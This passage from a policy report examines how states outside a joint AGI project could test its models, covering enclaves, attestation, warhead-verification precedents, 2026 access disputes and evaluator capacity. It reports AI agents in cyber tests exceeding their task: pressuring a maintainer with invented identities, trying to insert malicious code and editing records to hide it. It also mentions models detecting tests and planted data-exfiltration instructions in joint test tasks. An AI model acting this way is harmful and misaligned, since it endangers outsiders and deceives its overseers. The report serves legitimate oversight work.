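7. The enclave puts the questions to the model, scores the answers, releases the number and shuts down.

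The enclave hides the weights from the state and the state's questions from the core. In principle, the state's code could also read activations inside the enclave and release only a probe's output. That would give the state some white-box access without showing its scientists any of the model's internals.

### What evaluators have tried so far

The first trial of this kind, in 2024, used no secret model or data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined ran it with GPT-2, an old public model, and five questions from a public biology set. The test took less than two hours once everything was in place. Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, and AISI could see the model's architecture.

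In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such tests with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight proprietary model that was no longer among Google's best. AVERI, an institute that works on independent AI audits, tested it with unused questions from the benchmark developer MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers.

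The Singapore test is close to what an outer-tier state would want, since a government institute from a small country tested a foreign company's private model without revealing its questions. Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at under 5%, citing measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia, and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

But the evaluators still had to take a lot on trust. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code, because Google could not easily run the model using only open-source components. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hashes. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the company that supplied the model and the cloud also supplied part of the evidence that the cloud was working as intended.

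Even a perfect version would depend on the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider not colluding against the user. That is a reasonable assumption in an ordinary commercial dispute between two companies, but a much weaker one for an outer-tier state, because the leading manufacturers of these chips are American and, under MacAskill's design, the United States would run the project from day to day. The state would have to believe that the American government would not secretly order an American company to help it cheat.

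Running the same test on chips from several manufacturers would give the state more confidence in the result, since the core would have to corrupt all of them to fake a consistent one. But as Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attestable Audits*, each additional type of enclave also holds the secrets, and a single broken one is enough to leak them. Adding manufacturers therefore makes the core's weights less safe.

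Size is another limit. The Gemini test used a single Nvidia chip, but a joint project's best model would presumably be among the largest in the world, and the largest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many machines. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to large clusters but had not done so as of November 2026.

An enclave also does not oblige anyone to use it. In the uses of OpenMined's system that Beers and Toner describe, model owners could approve or refuse every question. Beers and Toner suggest legislation as a backstop. A treaty would similarly have to specify when the core could refuse to run a test it was not allowed to read.

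### Is the tested model the one in use?

The core could pass a test with one model and then deploy another. Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol to detect this. During the audit, the enclave computes a hash of the weights, and the chip signs a statement that ties this hash to the test and its result. The statement goes into a public log. When the developer loads a model to serve users, a second enclave computes the model's hash and stops if it does not match the log. Users can receive a signed record linking an answer they received to the audited model.

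The prototype ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). The enclave produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Google's later test suggests that most of this cost came from not using GPUs rather than from the enclave.

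The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51% on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. Their protocol can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. A state should insist on testing the uncompressed model if the hardware allows it.

Attestation also covers only participating machines, so it can show that a particular server is running the audited model, but not that the core isn't running another model elsewhere, for example for internal use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious scheme, in which the chips used for training could prove that developers had run certain automated tests at regular intervals. A joint project could build such hardware into its data centres from the start, but would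 need to decide early.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The core would first publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, binds the core to those weights without disclosing them. It would then run the model on the state's questions and produce a proof that the answers came from the committed weights. The state could check the proof without seeing the weights.

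Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the developer also sees the whole test in existing proposals for audits, so the proofs protect the developer's secrets but not the tester's. The proofs may be useful for spot checks on a few answers, but enclaves are more realistic for large secret tests.

### What Britain and Norway tried with warheads

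Arms control has faced the same difficulty for decades. Inspectors need to examine a nuclear warhead to confirm that a country is dismantling it, but a close look could teach them how to build one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from helping other states build nuclear weapons, and forbids those states from seeking such help. In 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway began to study how a state without nuclear weapons could take part in these inspections. They believed that no nuclear and non-nuclear state had worked together on this before.

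Their main technical project was an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and reveals only whether the object passed. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) describes the first version. A detector measured gamma radiation from a sealed container, and an electronic unit compared it with the radiation expected from the declared material. A green light meant the material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted the data.

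The two countries tried out the device in Norway in June 2009, in an exercise with invented countries. Torland, a nuclear power, had promised to dismantle its last ten Odin bombs, and it invited inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons, to follow the dismantling of one. Norwegians played the nuclear power and the British played the inspectors, reversing their real roles to avoid giving away secrets. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the bomb's core.

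Torland controlled the inspectors' access closely. It checked their identities, took their phones and watches, had them notionally change into clothes it provided, and searched them with a metal detector. Escorts went everywhere with them, and covers hid sensitive objects. The inspectors wrote in numbered notepads, which the hosts collected and read at the end of each visit. The hosts supplied all the equipment in the secure area and took the measurements while the inspectors watched. Over several days, the inspectors tracked the bomb from container to container using seals, cameras and radiation checks. Both prototypes of the information barrier worked.

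Giving both sides reason to trust the green light was harder. Inspectors may suspect that a device built by the hosts has a hidden switch that always turns the light green, while hosts may suspect that one built by the inspectors secretly records the measurements. The two countries therefore designed the device together, from simple commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the hosts to replace any module, then take the original away to examine it. Afterwards they could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which was the one they would most want to see. In the 2009 exercise, nobody checked whether the hosts had tampered with the equipment they supplied.

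A second exercise, in December 2010, went less well. This time Norway played the inspectors at a real British nuclear weapons site, and the British hosts had instructions to put security first and not to volunteer help. The inspectors received no building plans or details of how the containers were made. They could not work out a suitable inspection strategy, left without a clear picture of the site, and worried that the hosts could "spoof" the radiation measurement. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that a separate American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed how easily such confidence can break down.

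The device improved, and by 2012 the developers were testing it at Dounreay in Scotland on real plutonium, in samples of several hundred grams. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments, reports that the device could now check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. This check identified weapons-grade plutonium in the laboratory. After eight years of work, though, the two governments still described interpreting results from an unknown object outside the laboratory as an unsolved challenge.

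This is a fairly discouraging precedent for enclaves, since two friendly governments with a simple device and one number to check did not fully solve the problem of trusting the device. An enclave is far more complicated, and its lowest layers of software are closed to inspection. The joint design is encouraging, because Norway did not have to accept a device built by Britain alone. An outer-tier state should likewise try to help build the testing system before it needs the results.

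### Where the comparison fails

AI models are easier to inspect than warheads in one respect, because a hash identifies the exact model in moments. The British inspectors had to use seals and cameras for days to be sure they were still following the same bomb.

But in the plutonium test, both governments knew which ratio they were measuring and what it indicated about the material. No such ratio exists for the safety of a model. The state and the core could agree that a model passes if it answers fewer than 50 of the 500 secret pathogen questions correctly, and an enclave could report the result reliably. They would still not know whether the model deceives its operators, or how skilled it is with a pathogen that the questions left out.

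A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. The enclave does not prevent the model from recognising a test, because it hides the questions from the developer but not from the model. Keeping the questions out of the training data removes one way for the model to recognise them, but it could still suspect a test from their style.

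A device that shows only a light also suits inspectors who know what they are looking for. If AISI had run its hacking test in an enclave that released only a score, it might never have learned that the model had tried to get into its evaluation systems. The state could ask for the full record of any session in which the model did something unusual, but the two sides would first have to define "unusual", and the core would worry about what else the record revealed. Sealed tests work best for narrow questions about known dangers. Open-ended investigation would still require people who could read transcripts and ask questions, which increases the risk of leaks.

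### Which research rivals can share most safely

The core and the outer tier could also do some of this work together, though the risk depends on the subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four dangers of such cooperation between geopolitical rivals such as the United States and China. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

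They judged two areas less risky than the others. The first is research on ways to verify claims about AI systems, such as enclaves and attestation. Verification mostly confirms what a party has already claimed, so it need not reveal how to build anything. The second is writing shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and incident-reporting standards, which mostly put common knowledge into an agreed form.

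Shared infrastructure and evaluations were judged riskier. Rivals could turn shared computing power to other uses. Evaluation methods can include techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which may improve the model as well as measure it. For instance, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks. Tests of hacking or weapons skills may also reveal what a government knows about those subjects.

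The study does not rule out cooperation in the riskier areas, and it does not weigh the benefits of any of them. It may be too cautious for this case, since many outer-tier states would be friendly with the core. Still, its ranking is a problem for these states, because the access they most want, to evaluate the models, falls in one of the riskier areas.

Verification research also has risks. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security, and a state that helped design a verification tool could hide a flaw in it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. They also cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation. Early versions of the locks were simple enough to explain without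 revealing anything about the weapons.

Outer-tier states could start on verification before a joint project exists. They could fund open enclave software whose hashes anyone can reproduce, extend it to models that need many machines, and pay people to attack it. None of this requires access to a frontier model, because they could practise on open ones.

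## Would the access survive a dispute with the leading state?

Even if a well-designed testing system protects both sides' secrets, the core can still refuse to run a test. It would be most tempted to refuse when relations with an outer-tier state were bad, or when a new model was so powerful that the leading state wanted to keep it to itself for a while. The closest evidence is from 2026, when the US government twice interrupted its allies' access to American models.

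### The June export order

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Most of the named partners were American. AISI also received the model, tested it in simulated cyberattacks and published the results, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Most other governments had no access.

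On 2 June, Anthropic announced it was widening the group. Around the same time, it offered access to the European Union, including the EU's cybersecurity agency. Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let US agencies test new models for 30 days before release. A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

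The government believed that someone had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that the risks were no different from those of models already on sale. Allied politicians were more concerned about their countries' dependence. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security also pointed out that the week before the government made Anthropic cut off US allies, a US directive had said that no company should be able to cut off an AI system that American forces depend on.

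On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the government lifted the order on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the European Commission was still negotiating for Mythos on 1 July, so the EU had probably lost an offer of access in June rather than access it was already using.

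The order lasted 18 days. It covered foreign employees, which is its most worrying feature for an outer-tier state. A scientist the state had placed inside the project would have lost access to the models on the same day as customers abroad, whatever the terms of the posting.

### The dispute over AISI

Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said the model was available only to some US organisations and that it was working with the government to include international partners. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

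The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

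The United States had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, who had lobbied for the change, said the next day that he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but he would not promise that the arrangement would last. In The Next Web's *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), he says that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

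The interruption had lasted 17 days, counting from the first report. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still thought AISI could no longer count on early access. AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and would need new legislation to get it.

The American reason has some force. If a model that can find unknown flaws in common software leaked, it would endanger anyone who had not yet fixed those flaws. This could justify giving US agencies a head start. It is a weaker reason for keeping the model from AISI, which tests for these dangers and might find something the Americans had missed.

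Giving US agencies a head start also makes the reviews take longer overall. If the agencies take 30 days and a second government then gets the 20 business days that the EU code recommends, the two reviews take about 58 days, compared with 30 if they run at the same time. A developer in a hurry will not want to wait the extra four weeks, so the second government will probably lose most of its review time or get the model after release.

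### Losing use and losing testing

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates three groups that seek access: governments, independent evaluators who need to test a model, and security teams that need to use it to repair their own systems. The disputes of 2026 affected access for testing differently from access for use.

| Episode | Access to use the model | Access to test the model |
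| --- | --- | --- |
| Export order, 12–30 June | Everyone lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5; selected US organisations got Mythos 5 back first | Safety institutes outside the US lost access |
| Release of Mythos 5.1, September | US organisations only | AISI did not get the model before release |
| White House request, reported 24 September, reversed by 11 October | Not the subject of the request | AISI was to wait until US agencies had finished |

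A government can regain use of a model without regaining the ability to test it properly. From 1 July, scientists in any country could query Fable 5 again, but only as customers, which gave them less access than even AL1. If a treaty promised only "access to the project's models", the core could offer a customer account and claim to have kept its word.

Delay also harms safety testing more than it harms cyber defence. A hospital that gets a security tool three weeks late is exposed in the meantime but can still repair its systems. After the same delay, a developer may already have released the model a safety institute was waiting to test, and the results would come too late to influence that decision.

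### What the EU can demand

The EU has the legal power that Britain lacks. Its AI Act, as amended, covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also evaluate the developer's model if these are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It must consult a board of the member states before it evaluates a model.

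The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it, and can have at least as much access as the developer's own employees. It can make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which would help keep test questions secret from the developer.

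These terms go beyond even AL3, and some of them would suit an outer-tier state well. The Commission may appoint outside experts. A developer can object that an expert fails the legal criteria, but the Commission decides, so developers can't veto experts the way states can veto nuclear inspectors. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. This could make it awkward to appoint METR or Apollo Research, which have agreements with the companies they assess.

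Refusal can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

So far, the Commission has reportedly used only the mildest of these powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's incidents, in which their models had broken into outside organisations, after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor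 the use of their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal cases might open that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). None of these reports describes an order to give access to a model, so the power that matters most here is still untested.

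The Act may also have a large gap. The Next Web reports that lawyers think its research exemption covers models in testing. Models that a developer uses only internally might be exempt for similar reasons, and a joint project could keep its most powerful models internal for a long time.

An American export order could widen the gap. If the United States forbids a company to offer a model abroad, the company may never place it on the EU market, and the Commission would then have little legal basis for demanding access. If the model is already on sale in Europe, the company could face a European order to grant access and an American order to refuse it. The Commission could fine the company for refusing, but could not protect it from American penalties if it complied. The June order did not settle which demand would prevail, because the EU's powers took effect seven weeks later.

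A legal right can also make voluntary cooperation harder. RUSI notes that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. AISI is not a regulator, which may be one reason companies were willing to give it access.

### Why a large market can ask for more

Any country could copy the AI Act, but few could enforce it against a foreign developer. A country's threat to enforce it is stronger when the developer would lose more by leaving.

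Suppose a company earns 20% of its worldwide revenue in the EU and 0.5% in a small country, and both threaten to fine it 3% of that worldwide revenue if it refuses access. The fine equals less than two months of its EU sales but six years of its sales in the small country. The company would probably grant access or pay the fine to stay in the EU, but it could stop selling in the small country. That country's citizens and businesses would then lose the model, so its government might not dare to threaten the fine.

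Competition between developers also gives customers some protection. While the EU was waiting for Mythos, it had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model from OpenAI. A joint project that had persuaded other states to stop building frontier models would have few competitors, so even a large market might have no other supplier.

Small states could bargain as a group. Chatham House suggests that a bloc of countries could have leverage over companies because companies want their customers' trust and a stable digital system. It also warns that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Britain is among the closest allies of the United States and still had to lobby for its access, which supports this warning.

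### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

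The guardrail on independent checks could help an outer-tier state, since the G20 includes both the United States and China. If the United States endorsed the principle, blocking a test would at least be more embarrassing for it. But the announcement does not specify who counts as an independent expert, what they may examine, or whether one government may exclude another's experts. Under the broadest reading, the United States could satisfy the guardrail with American experts alone.

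AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and these may settle some of this. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A small state could gain a lot from that, but like Britain, it would stop getting test results whenever AISI lost access.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it passes dedicated domestic legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. A British law could make a voluntary arrangement binding on companies that sell in Britain, though it would face the same conflict with American orders as the EU's law.

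### What might make a treaty right hold

A treaty would bind the leading state itself, which neither a company's promise nor another country's law can do. But governments sometimes break treaties, so the wording would have to make breaking this one difficult or damaging for the leading state. Four designs seem worth considering.

The treaty could forbid the project to deploy a model until outer-tier scientists had worked with it for a fixed period, such as 20 business days. If the core withheld the model, it would delay its own release. Only days when the scientists can work with the model should count, so that the core can't meet the requirement by offering access and then interrupting it.

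The word "deploy" leaves a loophole, because the core could use a model internally for months and call that research. Models can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. If the treaty counted internal use as deployment, the core would probably insist on an exception for emergencies and then decide for itself what counted as one, most likely during the dispute that the clause was meant to survive. Companies also lobby against long periods. The period in Trump's executive order was reportedly cut from 90 days to 30 after companies objected.

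Another design would place copies of the model, or the data centres that run it, in several states. MacAskill's draft already gives the founders pieces of the encrypted weights. The project could also split the decryption key among seven states, some of them in the outer tier, so that any four could unlock a copy for testing inside an enclave. Then the leading state could not block a test alone, and no single outer-tier state could take the model.

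But a copy goes out of date. If AISI had held a copy of Mythos 5 in September, it would still not have had Mythos 5.1. The state hosting the machines could also take its time trying to break into them, and four states that could unlock the model for a test might find a way to unlock it for other purposes. The core would therefore probably resist this design more than the other designs. Hosting the machines abroad is also not enough by itself, because the June order applied to foreign nationals everywhere and an American company running a data centre abroad would have had to obey it.

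A neutral custodian could hold the model instead and run tests for all the members. This would make it politically harder for the leading state to refuse access, because it would be refusing every member at once. Chatham House names Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as possible hosts for emergency talks between governments, and they might also be suitable hosts for a custodian.

A custodian would be hard to place beyond the leading state's reach. One in the United States would have to obey American orders, and one elsewhere could receive the weights only if the United States allowed their export. The custodian would also depend on the core for every new model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it, but its origin did not protect its access in September.

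Finally, the treaty could impose consequences for a refusal automatically, without a vote. If testing had not begun within ten days of a request, members might suspend their payments or close their markets to the model. In a more serious case, outer-tier states might be free to resume frontier training. The treaty would have to count a long delay as a refusal, because in September the White House asked only that AISI wait.

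Such penalties also hurt the states that impose them. A state that closes its market deprives its own businesses of the model, and one that had given up frontier training would need a long time to restart it. Both of the 2026 disputes ended within three weeks, before a threat like that could have had much effect. If several states resumed training, they would bring back the race that the project was supposed to prevent.

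A smaller penalty might be more credible. The treaty could add a day or two to the wait before a model's deployment for every day the core withheld it from outside testers. The outer-tier states would give up little, and the delay would affect the core immediately. But the leading state would run the data centres, and if it deployed the model anyway, the other members would still have to find out and agree on a response.

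## Do outer-tier states have the people and resources to use it?

Even if the core gives an outer-tier state a new model on time, as promised, the state still needs people who can test it, and few governments employ any.

### What a competent team needs

A team that tests frontier models needs engineers skilled in elicitation and specialists in each danger it tests for. For example, testing what a model knows about pathogens takes someone with enough virology to write good questions and to judge whether a confident answer is actually dangerous. The team also needs interpretability researchers to study the model's internals, and the developers want to hire them too.

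Testing models also takes a lot of computing power. In July 2026, AISI warned that low-budget tests can make a model look worse at hacking than it is, because models solve harder tasks when they can compute for longer. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". AISI has released an open-source tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. That would save a small institute some money, but hard tests would still be expensive.

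The team also needs test questions that no developer has seen and a secure place to keep them. All of this must exist before the model arrives, because the 20 business days that the EU code recommends for testing are too short to recruit a team and write a private test set.

### AISI and the smaller institutes

Britain has gone furthest in building such a team. AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of roughly 100 employees in all, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. On 24 October the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The business magazine Raconteur reports that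 AISI has evaluated 22 models, with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or get them to perform illicit tasks. That count dates from early 2026 at the latest, so it is probably too low now.

AISI took more than two years to grow to this size. It had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, and it could recruit in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Most outer-tier states would probably need longer.

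The other institutes are much smaller. Canada launched its own in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. Singapore's institute grew out of a university research centre that the government had set up in 2022 with S$50 million. Kenya's institute works in a region with very little computing power. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.

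A small institute can do serious work if it chooses a narrow subject. Singapore used its own secret questions to test Google's private Gemini model, and it has led international tests of how models behave in different languages. The French institute, INESIA, gives similar advice to evaluators with limited resources. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA recommends that they first settle which decision the work will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with light tests to see whether a deeper look is worthwhile. An outer-tier state that followed this advice might leave bioweapons research to the UK and spend its whole budget on looking for hidden loyalties in models.

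### When the test itself does harm

A state that tests dangerous models also has to contain them. On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed that models had acted against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) said the models "went rogue".

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains how this happened. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI agent to attack, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond their task and took a total of 19 actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single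 run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the attempts.

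One agent also left public instructions for other agents on the same challenge to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This endangered outsiders, and it also spoiled the measurement because the runs were no longer independent.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their sandbox. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. The team then stopped every run within an hour. It had found the problem through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

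AISI staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in cyber ranges. AISI is adding finer controls on what agents can reach, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also searching its past tests for similar behaviour and plans an outside review by METR. On 1 October, AISI reported that it had made some of the security changes and still had work to do.

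An institute without its own security team might have heard about the attack from the victim. The core would then have a fair reason to refuse that institute any model version without safeguards. The core could offer to contain the tests on its own servers, but then the institute would lose its privacy. Sealed enclaves are a poor fit for an agent that needs tools and a realistic network to attack, so a state that wants to test agents privately will have to pay for containment itself.

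### The international network and its joint tests

States can share some of this work. The institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the British press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NAAIMES's first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable.

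The network has published three joint tests. The first, in 2024, was a trial run on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes as testing how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of AI models as judges of the answers varied with the language and the type of harm. This is a good reason to include small countries, because a tester who works only in English would miss a safeguard that fails in Kiswahili.

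The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Britain led a strand on hacking, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Singapore strand. The institutes assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent outright to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools, so their actions could not affect the real world. Two AI judges scored each attempt, and then human annotators, who could see the judges' scores, scored it too.

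The institutes passed an agent on a harmful task only if it refused, and failed it if it refused an innocent one. They also measured how often the human and AI judges disagreed, which matters for a small team because human annotation is slow. The annotators could see the AI scores, so the true disagreement may be larger than measured.

These exercises were practice in how to test models. Seah and colleagues state that test results were not their main concern, and they call the models only A, B, C and D, so no government could use the report to decide whether to admit a product. All but ten of the tasks came from public datasets, which a developer could have trained on. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. The third report lists 70 contributors from nine members, fewer people than AISI has on its technical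 staff.

Kenya's researchers wrote the ten new tasks, on frauds such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. They also translated and annotated material in Kiswahili. But Singapore ran the tests in that strand, with France and South Korea running variations. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran the hacking tests. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. They distinguish authority over the design of a test from authority over its infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, money and model access that the test depends on. Kenya gained some authority over design but none over infrastructure. Adan and colleagues add that this doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

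### What members do not see

Belonging to the network gives an institute no right to test an unreleased model or to see what another member found in one. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), written from the point of view of the two best-informed institutes, shows why that is likely to remain so. Thurnherr asks whether a piece of information contains a company's secrets, and whether leaking it could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, Thurnherr recommends that the institutes share it with the network. If either is yes, they should keep it back, or perhaps share it with a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases one by one.

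| Thurnherr's category | What falls in it | What an outer-tier state would get from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | The means to build a team |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research, detailed test methods, risk forecasts, test results after a model's release | Knowledge of models already in use, and some help in testing them |
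| "High Trust": do not share with the network for now | Access to unreleased models, test results before release, company secrets such as weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | Evidence in time to object to a release |

Detailed test methods are in the middle category because they include ways of drawing dangerous abilities out of a model, which would help criminals as well as evaluators. Pre-release test results are in the last category, mainly because companies might stop cooperating with an institute that shared them. Information is more restricted the more useful it is for decisions about a particular model.

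Britain's agreements look much like this. According to AISI, its 2024 agreement with the United States covered joint testing, shared access to models and exchanges of staff, while its May 2026 agreement with Australia covers best practice and research findings. Australia is a close intelligence ally, so a more distant state could hardly expect better terms.

Part of Thurnherr's reasoning would not apply to a joint AGI project. The UK and US institutes have to keep companies willing to cooperate, though Thurnherr notes that this willingness would matter less if the institutes could compel disclosure. A treaty could require the project to send its test results to every member before a release, and no company could respond by withdrawing. The fear of leaks would remain, and would probably be stronger because the models would be more powerful.

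### How the test-ban treaty shares its data

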